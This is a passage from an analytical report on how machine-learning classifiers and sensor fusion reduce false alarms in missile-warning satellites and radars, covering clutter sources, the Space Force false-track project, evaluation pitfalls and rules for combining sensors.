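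A learned rule can combine the features better than older software does. Older software often requires each measurement to pass its own threshold, so it rejects a missile that is very bright but slightly unsteady.

| Rule | Missiles detected | False alarms per 10,000 background events |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness above 2 | 84% | 228 |
| Brightness above 3 | 50% | 13 |
| Both features above 2 | 71% | 5 |
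| Both features above 1.6 | 84% | 28 |
| Sum of the features above 4.6 | 84% | 6 |

At the same detection rate, the sum rule produces about a fifth as many false alarms as the two separate thresholds. An engineer would find the sum rule by hand when there are only two simple features. Perhaps nobody would find a comparable rule for 30 features that interact in odd ways, so there is a good case for using a classifier fitted to data there. Measuring its benefit requires giving the classifier and a good hand-written rule the same features and comparing their false-alarm rates at the same detection rate.

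The example also assumes that the two features' errors are independent, which favors the classifier. If the same cloud makes a spot both brighter and steadier, the second feature partly repeats the first. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the false-alarm rate at 84 percent detection falls only to about 0.7 percent, and with a perfect correlation it does not fall at all. Dozens of features may therefore provide much less information than they would if their errors were independent.

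### Training a classifier

To train a classifier, engineers need past events already known to be real or false. The proof-of-concept study for the Space Force's false-track software used more than 100,000 real and false tracks, according to Sodders (2023), *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*. The algorithms draw on operational logs and analyse dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude. Sodders also reports about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. At that ratio, a classifier that labelled every track false would be right 99.9 percent of the time but miss every missile, so overall accuracy is a useless measure of its performance.

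The Space Force has published little about how it trained its classifier. NASA has published much more about a similar classifier that detects bolides (very bright meteors) in data from lightning detectors on two weather satellites. A bolide seen from above is a brief moving light, and lightning and sun glint can look like one. *An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM* (Smith, Morris and colleagues, 2021) explains each step.

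The team began with six hand-written filters. Each scored one property, such as the straightness of the path, and the software multiplied the scores and compared the product with a threshold. In little over a year the filters produced about 64,000 detections. People sifted these and confirmed a few hundred bolides for each satellite, which became the positive examples. For negative examples the team took a random 2 percent of all the clusters of light in the data, more than a million for one satellite, and assumed that almost none were bolides, though a few surely were and so had the wrong label.

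The team then used the six filter scores as features and added three more to address known mistakes: the total energy of the flash, the smoothness of its rise and fall, and its distance from the point on Earth where the sun's reflection should appear. They trained a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, chosen to best separate the labelled examples. The share of trees that classify an event as a bolide is the confidence score. The team held back a third of the data to test the forest on events it had not been trained on.

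The forest still needs a threshold, but it applies to the confidence score rather than to any single measurement. Smith and his co-authors chose 0.6 because it gave about five detections a day, which people could check comfortably, compared with 100 to 200 from the filters. On one satellite, the share of detections that were known bolides rose from 1.6 to 45.9 percent, and the share of known bolides that the software found also rose slightly. The researchers attribute the earlier results to the filters' rigid yes-or-no boundaries. But three new features, which the old filters did not have, made up about a quarter of the total importance the forest assigned to its features. The improvement therefore came from both having more information and combining it better, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

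A weak baseline can also make a classifier look better than it is. *Comparing a gradient boosting algorithm to the GOES FDC for wildfire detection* (2026) found that a learned model beat the operational fire-detection product for the same satellite images on every overall measure. But the operational product detected almost nothing at night, so part of the learned model's advantage may come from a weakness that engineers could fix by hand.

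The choice of training examples can decide which method performs better. Bauw trained a neural network to find closely spaced targets in simulated radar signals. When the training set contained only clean echoes, the network detected fewer targets than a standard CFAR system. After Bauw added distorted echoes and signals with no target, it detected more, although it still did worse on weak echoes. A missile-warning team faces the same choice with fewer real examples. Li, Yan and colleagues in China simulated the Earth's background radiation because real images in the wavelengths that warning satellites use are hard to obtain (*Research on simulation of earth background radiation in infrared early warning satellite detection waveband*, 2019).

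New weapons cause the difficulty that Falcone and colleagues foresaw. Someone speaking about the Space Force software told C4ISRNET that when a country changes or introduces a weapon, developers have to add it to the training scenarios. A brightness threshold needs no such update and will detect any missile that is bright enough.

### Weighing the two errors

Labelled data can show how often each error occurs at each threshold, but they can't show which error is worse. Someone has to decide that. In the simplest treatment, the system should report an event when its likelihood ratio exceeds

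 × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

In the earlier example of a single brightness reading, suppose one event in 1,000 is a missile. If the designers count a missed missile and a false alarm as equally bad, the best threshold is 3.8. The system then misses 79 percent of missiles but makes few errors in total, because missiles are rare. If they count a missed missile as 1,000 times worse, the best threshold drops to 1.5, and the system detects 93 percent of missiles and wrongly reports 6.7 percent of background events as missiles. A developer who sets the computer to minimise the number of errors has chosen the first design, perhaps without noticing.

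The harm from an error also depends on the level at which it occurs. An attack missed at the level of tracks may be impossible to recover later, so a classifier that screens tracks should discard only those it can rule out with very high confidence. The people who build these systems also differ in which error worries them most. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) cites an analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors were mainly concerned with missed detections, unlike American military analysts.

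A single system can be stricter in some circumstances than in others. *PyLMT* (2025) describes telescope software that sends candidates from a category with many past false positives to a strict classifier and the rest to a lenient one. A warning system could similarly be stricter wherever sun glint is likely, but a real missile launched from such a place would also face the stricter test.

The classifier's effect also depends on where it is placed in the detection process. In their review, Li and his colleagues propose building a library of the features of known false targets and training a classifier on it. When a target exceeded the alarm threshold, the software would compare it with the library and tell the operator if it looked false. Used this way, the classifier can only remove alarms. It never receives the faint missiles that the threshold has already rejected, so it cannot improve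 detection unless engineers also lower the threshold.

### Clutter

A missile's exhaust contains hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, which radiate strongly at wavelengths around 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. The same gases in the lower atmosphere absorb those wavelengths, so the ground looks dark to a satellite observing in these bands, and a rising plume stands out. The satellite still detects large fires and volcanoes. In space, the moon and sunlit satellites can look like missiles because they move across the sensor in a similar way. Li, Song and colleagues (2019) studied the radiation from such objects in *Radiation characteristics analysis of space false alarm sources for infrared early warning satellite*. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so the natural check is to compare a detection with NORAD's catalogue of objects in space.

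The Chinese review also mentions hot aircraft engines, reporting that on 2 December 1990, hours before Iraq launched Scud missiles, an American warning satellite raised an alarm over what turned out to be a B-52 bomber. A bomber flies level for hours at a fairly constant speed, whereas a missile climbs, accelerates and burns out within minutes, so a few successive positions should usually be enough to distinguish them.

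A fixed brightness threshold can reject most fires without machine learning. Nearly all fires are smaller than the roughly one square kilometre that a single pixel covers, so the satellite registers each as a point of light and cannot use its shape to identify it. In *Radiation Interference Characteristics of Sub-pixel Fire Points on Infrared Early Warning Satellite*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2021) calculated how bright 11,480 fires, recorded by a research satellite in August 2018, would look to an American warning satellite. They compared the fires with the plume of a Titan IIIB rocket at an altitude of 18 kilometres. In the shorter-wavelength band 45 fires were brighter than the plume, and in the longer-wavelength band 723 were. With a threshold set at the plume's brightness, using the shorter band instead of the longer one would therefore cut false detections from these fires by 94 percent.

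The ratio between the bands is a second feature. The plume was about three times as strong in the shorter band as in the longer one. Most fires were stronger in the longer band, with a median of 7 kilowatts per steradian (a measure of power in a given direction) in the shorter band and 44 in the longer. But hotter fires radiate more of their energy at short wavelengths, so the fires bright enough to pass the threshold are probably the ones whose ratio is most like a rocket's, and brightness and ratio are not independent. Motion is more dependable, since a fire stays where it is. A small missile is much dimmer than a Titan, and a threshold low enough to detect it would let through many more fires.

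### Weather

Weather usually interferes with infrared satellites through bright clouds that shift or brighten between images, and with radars through rain and other echoes in the air. Speed distinguishes most of these signals from a long-range missile, because even a violent wind moves at around 100 metres a second, while the missile reaches several kilometres a second. Speed is less useful in the first moments of flight, when the missile is also slow.

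Lightning is a harder problem for a satellite sensor. Smith and his co-authors describe it as a series of abrupt flashes scattered over an area, whereas a meteor brightens gradually and moves in a straight line. Their smoothness feature counts how often the light rises and drops back. A missile's plume should also burn more steadily than lightning. The people who checked the detections also laid each event over weather images and trusted it more when there was no storm nearby. That makes sense for meteors, which occur regardless of the weather. But a missile can be launched beneath a storm and first appear as it comes out of the cloud top, and a classifier that has learned to treat detections above storms as false could discard it.

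### Sun glint

Glint depends on the angle between the sun, the reflecting surface and the satellite, so that angle is the most useful feature. Smith and his team calculated where the sun's reflection should appear at each moment and measured how far each event was from that point. Glints also tend to last longer than meteors, often brighten and fade symmetrically, and wander across the ground as waves change the reflection, whereas a missile keeps to a consistent course.

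The infrared bands help less with reflected sunlight than with fires. The sun is so hot that its light is stronger in the shorter band. The ratio is about five to one if we treat the sun as a blackbody at 5,772 kelvin, as Li and his colleagues do in their fire study. Air and cloud absorb some of each band and change the ratio before the light reaches the satellite. Even so, a rule that accepted anything stronger in the shorter band could reject most fires and still accept reflected sunlight, so the programmer or the classifier also needs the sun angle.

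It is reasonable to doubt a detection near the predicted reflection point, but the system should not dismiss it automatically. The geometry that produced the Soviet false alarm of 1983 recurs, and anyone can calculate when. If a classifier learned from a thousand glints that every detection near that point is false, an attacker could launch when the reflection crossed the launch area. A better rule would require stronger evidence from the object's motion near that point and keep tracking it.

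### Benign launches

The Titan IIIB in the fire study was a satellite launcher from a rocket family derived from a nuclear missile. Its plume could serve as the standard for missile detection because launcher and missile plumes look alike in infrared. No improvement in measuring brightness or wavelength will distinguish a peaceful launch from an attack during the first minutes.

According to the Chinese review, American infrared satellites recorded more than 8,000 infrared events in 2014, of which 403 were missiles. Even a classifier that removed every fire and glint would have left those 403 missiles, none of which was part of a nuclear attack on the United States.

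The first useful feature is the launch site. A rocket from a known space centre is less suspicious than one from a missile field, although some countries launch space rockets and missiles from the same place, and submarines have no fixed launch site. The next features are direction and then trajectory. A satellite launcher turns steadily towards the horizontal and keeps accelerating until it reaches orbital speed, while a ballistic missile never reaches that speed and falls back. A test missile and an attack may differ only in where they come down, and until the engine shuts down, every further second of thrust moves the predicted point of impact, as it did for the Soviet training missiles of March 1980.

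The remaining information has to come from outside the sensors. A launch notice, like the one that never reached the Russian radar crew in 1995, gives a place, a period and usually a direction, and software can check a new track against all three without being trained. But the comparison has to be strict, because a notice for one rocket does not cover a second one launched from somewhere else a minute later.

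## Checking the measured reductions

The best public evidence of how a learned classifier performs on real missile-warning tracks comes from a US Space Force project called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. Anita McCorvey, whose group maintains the warning satellites and their ground systems, proposed it with her team in 2022, in a staff competition at Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment. The proposal won $3 million towards a total budget of $5.4 million. Sodders reports that in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the software removed 80 percent of the false ones and discarded no real events.

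The tracks came from the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main American warning satellites. Older software picks out the bright spots and links them into tracks, which the classifier receives. The classifier checks dozens of features of each track. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, which is building the software, told C4ISRNET that these include shape, speed and altitude, and that the software compares each object with "profiles" of proven characteristics. McCorvey's team planned to add the classifier to the operational system without disturbing the existing processing algorithms, and if that works, it can only remove tracks.

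### The monthly arithmetic

According to Sodders, Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That implies about 5.4 real events a month. Cutting false alarms by 80 percent would leave about 1,300 a month, or 240 for each real event.

| | Before | After an 80% cut | After a 70% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events a month | about 5 | about 5 | about 5 |
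| False tracks a month | about 6,500 | about 1,300 | about 1,950 |
| False tracks for each real event | 1,200 | 240 | 360 |
| Average time between false tracks | 7 minutes | 33 minutes | 22 minutes |

The last column is needed because Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, a page on the company's website, puts the reduction at 70 percent. The lower number may be an earlier target or a more cautious estimate, or the two figures may describe different sets of tracks. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* applies the 80 percent only to satellites in geosynchronous orbit, but SBIRS also has sensors in highly elliptical orbits. If seven-eighths of the false tracks came from the geosynchronous satellites and the classifier did nothing about the rest, the overall reduction would be 70 percent. This explanation is a guess, and nobody has published the split.

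Either reduction would greatly lighten the operator's workload. If dismissing a false track takes a minute (an invented figure), the 80 percent cut would reduce the work from 108 hours a month to 22. But 99.6 percent of the tracks that get past the classifier would still be false, so an operator who treated such a track as a sign of an attack would nearly always be wrong.

The reduction is only in false tracks, so it does not necessarily mean fewer false event reports or false warnings to leaders. Neither Space Systems Command nor Northrop Grumman gives figures for those reports or warnings.

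The figure of five real events a month is also hard to reconcile with other counts. According to the Chinese review of false-alarm suppression, American satellites recorded 403 missiles in 2014, or about 34 a month. Hayes's figure of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley implies at least 540 a month, assuming three shifts a day. Real launches also come in bursts. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that SBIRS helped warn American and Israeli forces of the Iranian strikes of April and October 2024, which it calls the largest missile attacks in history.

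Perhaps McCorvey's team counted a whole salvo as one event, or counted only certain kinds of launch. The counting method doesn't affect the 80 percent figure, but it does change the ratio of false tracks to real missiles. With 34 real missiles among 6,500 tracks, there would be about 190 false tracks for each real one before the reduction and 38 after it. With 540 real missiles, there would be 11 before and about two after. A claim that the software leaves "240 false alarms per missile" therefore depends on the team's definition of a real event, which Sodders does not give.

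### How much the proof of concept proves

The study's most reassuring result is that it lost no real events, but the strength of that result depends on how many real events it contained. If the 100,000 tracks had the usual mix of one real event for every 1,200 false ones, they included only about 83 real events, gathered over some 15 months. The team may well have added more from older records, as developers often do when one class is rare. A perfect score on 83 real events would be much weaker evidence of a low miss rate than a perfect score on several thousand.

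The way the team chose the cut-off on the classifier's score also matters. If the lowest-scoring real missile in the records scores 0.31, an engineer who sets the cut-off at 0.30 will discard no real missiles from those records, however poor the classifier is. The 80 percent would still be informative, because a poor classifier would score many false tracks above the cut-off. But the zero would result from where the cut-off was set, and the next real missile might score 0.25. The usual safeguard is to fix the cut-off first, then test it on tracks that were not used to train the classifier or choose the cut-off. The team may have done this, but it is not in the public descriptions.

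The 80 percent reduction is measured against the existing system, not against a hand-written rule using the same features. If such a rule could remove 70 percent, the harder-to-check classifier would add only ten percentage points.

The study still has merit because it used real operational data, which is rare in this field, and reported both kinds of error. A cut of 80 percent on 100,000 tracks is also far too large to be luck. The study supports the conclusion that most false tracks from these satellites, during the logged period, had measurable properties that set them apart from the real missiles in the same logs.

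### Whether operators still see the rejected tracks

The two organisations behind the software describe its output differently. Space Systems Command says it is meant to reduce the false events "presented to operators". McCorvey wanted to reduce what operators have to read and evaluate, so that they only need to make the final decision. Two months later, Stengel described a system that flags a track as probably not a missile but still presents it to the operator, who decides.

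If the software hides the tracks it rejects, the operator has less work, but a real missile rejected by mistake is missed at this stage. If it only labels the doubtful tracks, the operator can still catch the mistake, but all 6,500 tracks remain on the screen. Suppose the classifier wrongly rejects one real missile in 1,000, and operators who see the rejected tracks recognise nine out of ten of those missiles. This stage then misses one real missile in 1,000 with hiding and one in 10,000 with labelling. Operators would probably recognise fewer than nine out of ten after seeing the label turn out right thousands of times in a row.

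Both descriptions could be accurate if the software moves doubtful tracks to a separate list that operators check when they have time. That might be the best compromise, although in missile warning they could check the list too late. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes an academic system for analysts of infrared satellite data. Besides a classifier and a filter for false data, it has a tool for comparing a track with historical ones, which gives analysts some way to check the software's output.

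### Did the software enter service?

Space Systems Command expected to accept the software for operations by the second quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in March 2025. There appears to be no public announcement that it did. The Space Force accepted a different SBIRS upgrade on 25 April 2025, which Space Systems Command says replaced 1960s-era ground equipment with modern mobile stations. The lack of an announcement proves little, because a $5.4 million addition to a secret system could easily go into use without one.

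A much larger change came that autumn, on 23 September 2025, when the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted new data-processing software as part of FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), the ground system that is meant to handle data from SBIRS and the satellites that follow it. This software is sometimes confused with Northrop's classifier, since both projects promised better processing of the same satellites' data in the same year. But a different company, SciTec, developed the FORGE processing software, and Space Operations Command (which uses the system), Space Systems Command (which bought it) and SciTec (2025) all announced the acceptance without mentioning the classifier.

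The classifier could still be used in FORGE. Space Operations Command says the system will take in capabilities from outside the FORGE programme, and SciTec planned four more major deliveries over the following two years. The classifier could equally have gone into the older ground software, as McCorvey's team intended, and be due for retirement with that software.

FORGE shows that some kind of machine learning has reached operational American missile warning. SciTec's executive director, Matt McHugh, said that the delivery had "AI/ML throughout the stack". Its effect on false alarms is unknown. McHugh stressed that the system is more sensitive, so that it detects more and stealthier threats, detects them sooner and tracks them for longer. This suggests that much of the improvement was in missing fewer missiles rather than raising fewer false alarms. *Mission Applications*, a page from another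 contractor, Kratos, says that machine learning reduced false detections and false tracks in the company's tools for SBIRS data, but it gives no numbers.

More sensitive sensors could also undo the gain from a false-track filter because, as Stengel pointed out, they produce more false tracks. If five times as many false tracks entered the classifier and it still removed 80 percent, operators would again see 6,500 a month.

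### Will the result hold for the next satellites?

The Space Force trained the classifier on SBIRS tracks, and SBIRS is no longer the newest part of the system. In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of its predecessor, the Defense Support Program, ending a series that began in 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The planned replacements for SBIRS have more sensitive sensors in similar high orbits. Many of the classifier's features should still work with them, because a missile's speed and altitude don't depend on which satellite observes it. Brightness and track length would probably change, and so would the mix of false tracks, since a more sensitive sensor detects faint clutter that the old one missed.

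Low orbits are a harder test. The Pentagon is building a network of at least 300 to 500 satellites there, partly to follow hypersonic missiles, which are dimmer than a rocket under power. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) explains the difficulty. A geosynchronous satellite stays over one area, so a forest fire appears in the same place from image to image. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and can observe a given area for only about ten of those minutes. The background therefore moves through its view, and software has to subtract that movement before it can tell whether a bright spot is moving. An error in the subtraction would make a stationary fire look like a moving object.

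Defence officials told GAO that detecting targets in heavy clutter was the most uncertain part of the new system. The agency building it replied that its contractors had demonstrated their clutter-suppression algorithms several times from orbit, against a range of targets. Those first satellites detected launches only when an operator had told them when to look. One contractor launched its satellites without onboard image-processing software, and the agency first uploaded it to one of them in March 2025, when the satellite had been in space for nearly two years. The next group, which began launching in September 2025, was to be the first to try detecting launches unprompted. A false-alarm rate from prompted observations would be misleadingly low, because a satellite that records for ten minutes around a known launch has hardly any opportunity to raise a false alarm.

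### Classifying objects on radar

The clearest official statement that the warning radars use machine learning concerns a different task, object classification. In October 2025 the Missile Defense Agency asked companies about the next version of its Advanced Object Classification software for the upgraded early warning radars. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* reports that the software contains 37 algorithms, makes some use of machine learning and needs no change to the radar hardware. The agency had already tested and fielded version 1.0.

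The software works on the middle part of a missile's flight, after the engine has burned out. By then the missile may have released a warhead, and the radar also detects the empty booster, fragments and perhaps decoys, all coasting along similar paths. The software has to sort these objects so that interceptors can aim at the warhead. In nearly all such cases there is a real missile, and an error means that a defender shoots at the wrong object or lets the warhead through. Better sorting would not remove false alarms caused by sun glint or by test data on a live display. It might help with an object like the spent rocket body that caused a false alarm at the Mount Hebo radar in 1979, if the developers trained the software on falling debris as well as on missiles.

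How well it works is not public. The notice to companies, the Missile Defense Agency's *Advanced Object Classification (AOC) 1.1* (2025), mentions improved accuracy but gives no detection rate, error rate or comparison with the earlier software. According to the notice, the new version will keep its classification data in a separate file, which the government can change when a new threat appears without going back to the developer for new software or another assessment. That would make it faster to adapt to new weapons, but the software in use would then differ somewhat from the version that was tested.

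The Pentagon evidently does not consider the problem solved. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request for proposals that the Defense Innovation Unit issued in September 2026. The unit complains that existing tools struggle to distinguish objects close together and to keep threat models current. It wants alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. Companies have to show "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing baseline systems. That is the right comparison to ask for, but a company that greatly improved detection while slightly increasing false alarms could presumably claim to have met the requirement.

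### A statistical comparison without data

*Enhancing Ballistic Missile Defence* (Rahman, 2025) appears to offer much stronger evidence. It compares missile defences with and without AI and finds a far lower false-positive rate in the AI systems, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁸. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if the two systems were the same, so a value this small looks like overwhelming evidence.

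However, Rahman's data come from a simulation with assumed error rates, not from a missile defence system. Rahman assumed a false-positive rate of 0.5 with AI and 0.15 without it, reasoning that an AI system would be more sensitive and so err on the side of caution. The article then reports a much lower false-positive rate with AI than without it. Its summary table swaps the labels of the false positives and false negatives, which changes the assumed false-positive rates to 0.2 with AI and 0.10 without it. The assumed rate is higher with AI in both versions, so both contradict the reported finding.

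The assumptions also contradict each other. With AI, the system is assumed to miss 20 percent of threats and misjudge half of all harmless objects. It is therefore right about 80 percent of threats and 50 percent of harmless objects, so its overall accuracy cannot exceed 80 percent, but Rahman gives 90 percent. Without AI, the same calculation gives an accuracy of at least 85 percent, but Rahman gives 70 percent.

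The published statistics, including the tiny p-value, are what a standard test would produce from 100 simulated values for each system. With 1,000 values, the p-value would have been even smaller. The p-value confirms that the computer drew the two sets of numbers from different settings, which the author already knew.

A second simulation fires 100 missiles at each system. The program draws a random number for each missile and counts an interception if the number is below 0.8 with AI or below 0.5 without it. The system with AI stopped 70 missiles and the one without stopped 55. Swapping the two settings would have made AI appear to weaken missile defence. The article's discussion of human oversight is reasonable, but the article adds no evidence on false alarms, and its conclusion should not be quoted as a measurement.

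### Results from civilian detection

Some civilian researchers face a similar problem and can publish their errors. The closest match is NASA's classifier for bright meteors, or bolides. Smith and his colleagues' results for one satellite work out to roughly 60 false detections per known bolide with the old hand-written filters and just over one with the classifier, a reduction of about 98 percent.

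This makes the Space Force's 80 percent cut in false missile tracks quite believable. Sun glint was among the main sources of error, the sensors are in geosynchronous orbit, and a classifier with the right features removed most of the false detections without missing more real events.

The miss rate carries over less well to missile warning. The NASA team could count a miss only if the bolide was already known, and most known bolides came from the old filters and the people who checked them. The miss rate therefore leaves out faint meteors that neither noticed. Missile warning has the same weakness wherever the labels come from operators' logs, since a launch that the old system failed to track may have left no entry. A missed launch would also matter far more than a missed meteor, which loses scientists one data point. And a country planning an attack might study what the classifier rejects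 and try to make its launch look similar, which meteors can't do.

Benchmarks for finding small targets in infrared images resemble missile warning less than they seem to. Researchers test networks on collections of pictures in which the target is a few bright pixels against cloud, sea or buildings, and compare them with older filters that pick out local bright spots. The better networks find well over 90 percent of the targets. But the false-alarm rate in these tests is usually the share of all pixels wrongly marked, and a rate that looks very low can still produce many errors in continuous use. At five in a million, a network that checks a million-pixel image every ten seconds would wrongly mark 43,200 pixels a day. Linking detections across images would remove many of these, so this is not the number of false tracks. Nearly every picture in such a collection also contains a target, whereas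 a warning satellite can go for hours without seeing a missile.

Earthquake early warning resembles missile warning less in its sensors but much more in its purpose, because the system has seconds to decide and then alerts people who will act on it. In 2025, Google and academic seismologists published results for the system built into Android phones, which detects shaking with the phones' motion sensors. In its first three years it sent alerts for 1,279 events, three of which were false. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once caused the third. There was no older phone network to compare it with, so the figures show what a large sensor network can achieve but not what machine learning adds. Missile warning also could not match the share of false alerts, about 0.2 percent, however good its software, because nuclear attacks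 are far rarer than strong earthquakes, which happen somewhere every week.

Conventional systems make such errors too. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's network of ground stations, warned people in California and Nevada of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened. The agency withdrew the alert.

The phone system's worst failure was a miss in February 2023, when it estimated a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Turkey at below magnitude 5 and sent its most urgent alert to only 469 phones. When the researchers ran a revised algorithm on the same data, it would have sent that alert to about 10 million. The original version had performed well on hundreds of ordinary earthquakes, but its developers could learn very little from them about how it would handle the rare one for which people most needed it. Similarly, the Space Force's logs contain many thousands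 of everyday tracks but no nuclear attack.

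## Combining sensors and keeping separate confirmation

Most of the measured reductions come from software that works on one type of sensor. Proponents expect a further gain from sensor fusion, or combining data from several sensors into one estimate or verdict. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, reports that the United States already uses conventional, rule-based programs to fuse data from several command centres for early warning. Any such program needs a rule for combining the data, and that rule affects the number of errors and whether fooling one sensor is enough to raise the alarm.

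### Requiring both sensors or accepting either

Suppose a satellite and a radar each detect 95 percent of missiles and wrongly report 1 percent of harmless events as missiles, and that their errors are independent. If a command centre requires both to report a missile, a harmless event causes a false alarm only when both sensors err, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. The centre detects 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, of missiles.

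If the centre accepts a report from either sensor, it misses a missile only when both sensors miss it, so it detects 99.75 percent of missiles. But it also accepts false event reports from either sensor, so about 2 percent of harmless events produce one.

Requiring both sensors to report an event cuts false event reports a hundredfold compared with a single sensor, but it nearly doubles the misses, from 5 percent to just under 10. Those misses matter most when the attacker fires only one missile. In an attack by five missiles, the chance that all five go unconfirmed is less than one in 100,000 if each miss is independent of the others. They would not be independent if the radar were broken, because it would miss all five.

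Requiring both sensors also works badly when one of them can hardly detect the target. As Richter and Tom point out, bombers and cruise missiles give off much less heat than a ballistic missile's plume. If the satellite detected only 30 percent of them, a system requiring both sensors would detect at most 30 percent, however good the radar was.

Strategic Command seems to apply its requirement less mechanically than this. According to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534 16 Missile EW and NC3*, the command uses dual phenomenology to determine the threat level of a possible missile event that satellites have detected. It presumably still treats an unconfirmed satellite detection as a possible threat, but at a lower level. Theatre commanders, who put speed first, are closer to accepting a detection from either sensor alone.

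With three or more sensors, engineers can also count votes. A counting rule is convenient because, as *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) notes, it works without any knowledge of how reliable each sensor is. But giving good and poor sensors equal votes can make detection less accurate. Suppose two poor sensors, which each detect 70 percent of missiles and wrongly report 20 percent of harmless events, join one of the good sensors above. A two-out-of-three vote detects 89 percent of missiles and wrongly reports 4.3 percent of harmless events. The good sensor alone does better on both measures because the poor ones can't outvote it.

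### Adding up the evidence

The remedy is to weight each report by its likelihood ratio, as with single brightness readings. A detection by the good sensor has a ratio of 95 to 1. No detection has a ratio of 5 to 99, so it is about 20 times as likely when there is no missile as when there is one. If the sensors' errors are independent, the software can multiply the ratios, or add their logarithms, and compare the result with a chosen threshold. When the good sensor reports a missile and the two poor ones don't, the vote would dismiss the report, but the combined ratio is still 13 to 1 in favour of a missile.

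*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the best possible rule for independent yes-or-no reports if engineers know each sensor's detection and false-alarm rates. In missile warning, engineers know the false-alarm rates much better than the detection rates, because they have many harmless events to count and no nuclear attacks.

With two equally good sensors that report only yes or no, weighting their reports adds nothing. Two detections have a combined ratio of 9,025, one detection and one silence 4.8, and two silences about 1 in 390. Wherever engineers set the cut-off between these values, they get either the rule that requires both sensors or the rule that accepts either one. To do better, the sensors have to report more than yes or no. Abdelkader and his co-authors explain that a yes-or-no report discards part of what the sensor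 measured, and that graded reports usually give better detection but need more communications capacity. The extra communication is a bigger problem for the small battery-powered sensors in their survey than for a missile warning network.

The gain from graded reports can be large. Suppose each sensor's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless events and on 3.97 for missiles. With a threshold of 2.33, each sensor detects 95 percent of missiles and falsely reports 1 percent of harmless events, as above. If the software instead adds the two readings, it can detect 97 percent of missiles, compared with 90 percent under the strict rule, at the same false-report rate. With a lower cut-off, it can match the lenient rule's 99.75 percent detection with about an eighth as many false reports.

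Part of this gain comes from weak signals. If both sensors read 2.2, neither reaches its threshold, so there is no alarm even under the rule that requires only one sensor to detect a missile. Each reading is 2.3 times as likely to come from a missile as from a harmless event, so together they favour a missile by 5.5 to 1. If the satellite reads 2.2 and the radar reads 0, the evidence is more than 1,000 to 1 against a missile. A weak signal from one sensor is therefore very little evidence of a missile when the other sensor should have detected it and did not.

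However, adding the readings also allows one sensor to raise the alarm alone. Suppose that sunlight off a cloud, as in 1983, gives the satellite a reading of 6 while the radar reads 0. The sum of 6 passes either cut-off, and the formula gives odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favour of a missile, because under a bell curve a harmless event almost never produces a reading of 6. If one harmless event in 1,000 is a glint, with a reading anywhere between 4 and 8, the same two readings give odds of 13 to 1 in favour of a harmless cause. The engineers could add glint to the model, but they can't be sure they have thought of everything that might cause a false reading. Requiring both sensors gives some protection even against causes that nobody has thought of.

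A compromise is to require both a high sum and a minimum reading from each sensor. The table compares the rules. Its last column shows how often each rule would produce a false event report if glint had already given the satellite a reading of 6.

| Rule | Missiles detected | False event reports, as a share of harmless events | False event reports during the glint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings above 2.33 | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
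| Either reading above 2.33 | 99.75% | 2% | 100% |
| Sum above 3.97 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 98% |
| Sum above 5.26 | 97% | 0.01% | 77% |
| Sum above 5.26 and both readings above 2 | 94% | 0.007% | 2% |

The rule in the last row detects more missiles than the strict rule and produces slightly fewer false event reports in ordinary conditions. It is almost as safe during the glint. These figures depend on the invented curves and on the assumption that errors are independent, but they show that engineers can use graded evidence while still requiring each sensor to have detected something.

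### What a learned model does differently

The rules so far combine sensors late, after separate software has reduced each sensor's data to a verdict or a score. Abdelkader and his colleagues distinguish this from two kinds of fusion that happen earlier in processing. In feature fusion, software extracts features from each sensor's data, and one model takes all the features together. In data fusion, the model takes the raw data from all the sensors.

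Earlier fusion lets the software check how the sensors' data fit together. Suppose a satellite reports a missile over the Pacific while a radar reports an object 2,000 kilometres away. The two reports satisfy the strict rule even though they cannot be about the same missile. A model that receives positions and speeds could learn that a real missile's radar track continues from the point where its plume went out. A programmer could write that check by hand, but might not be able to write a rule for how a plume's changing brightness relates to the size of the object the radar detects minutes later.

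A learned model also estimates from examples how much to rely on each sensor and how correlated their errors are, so nobody has to supply those figures. To do this, it needs examples of the same event from every sensor.

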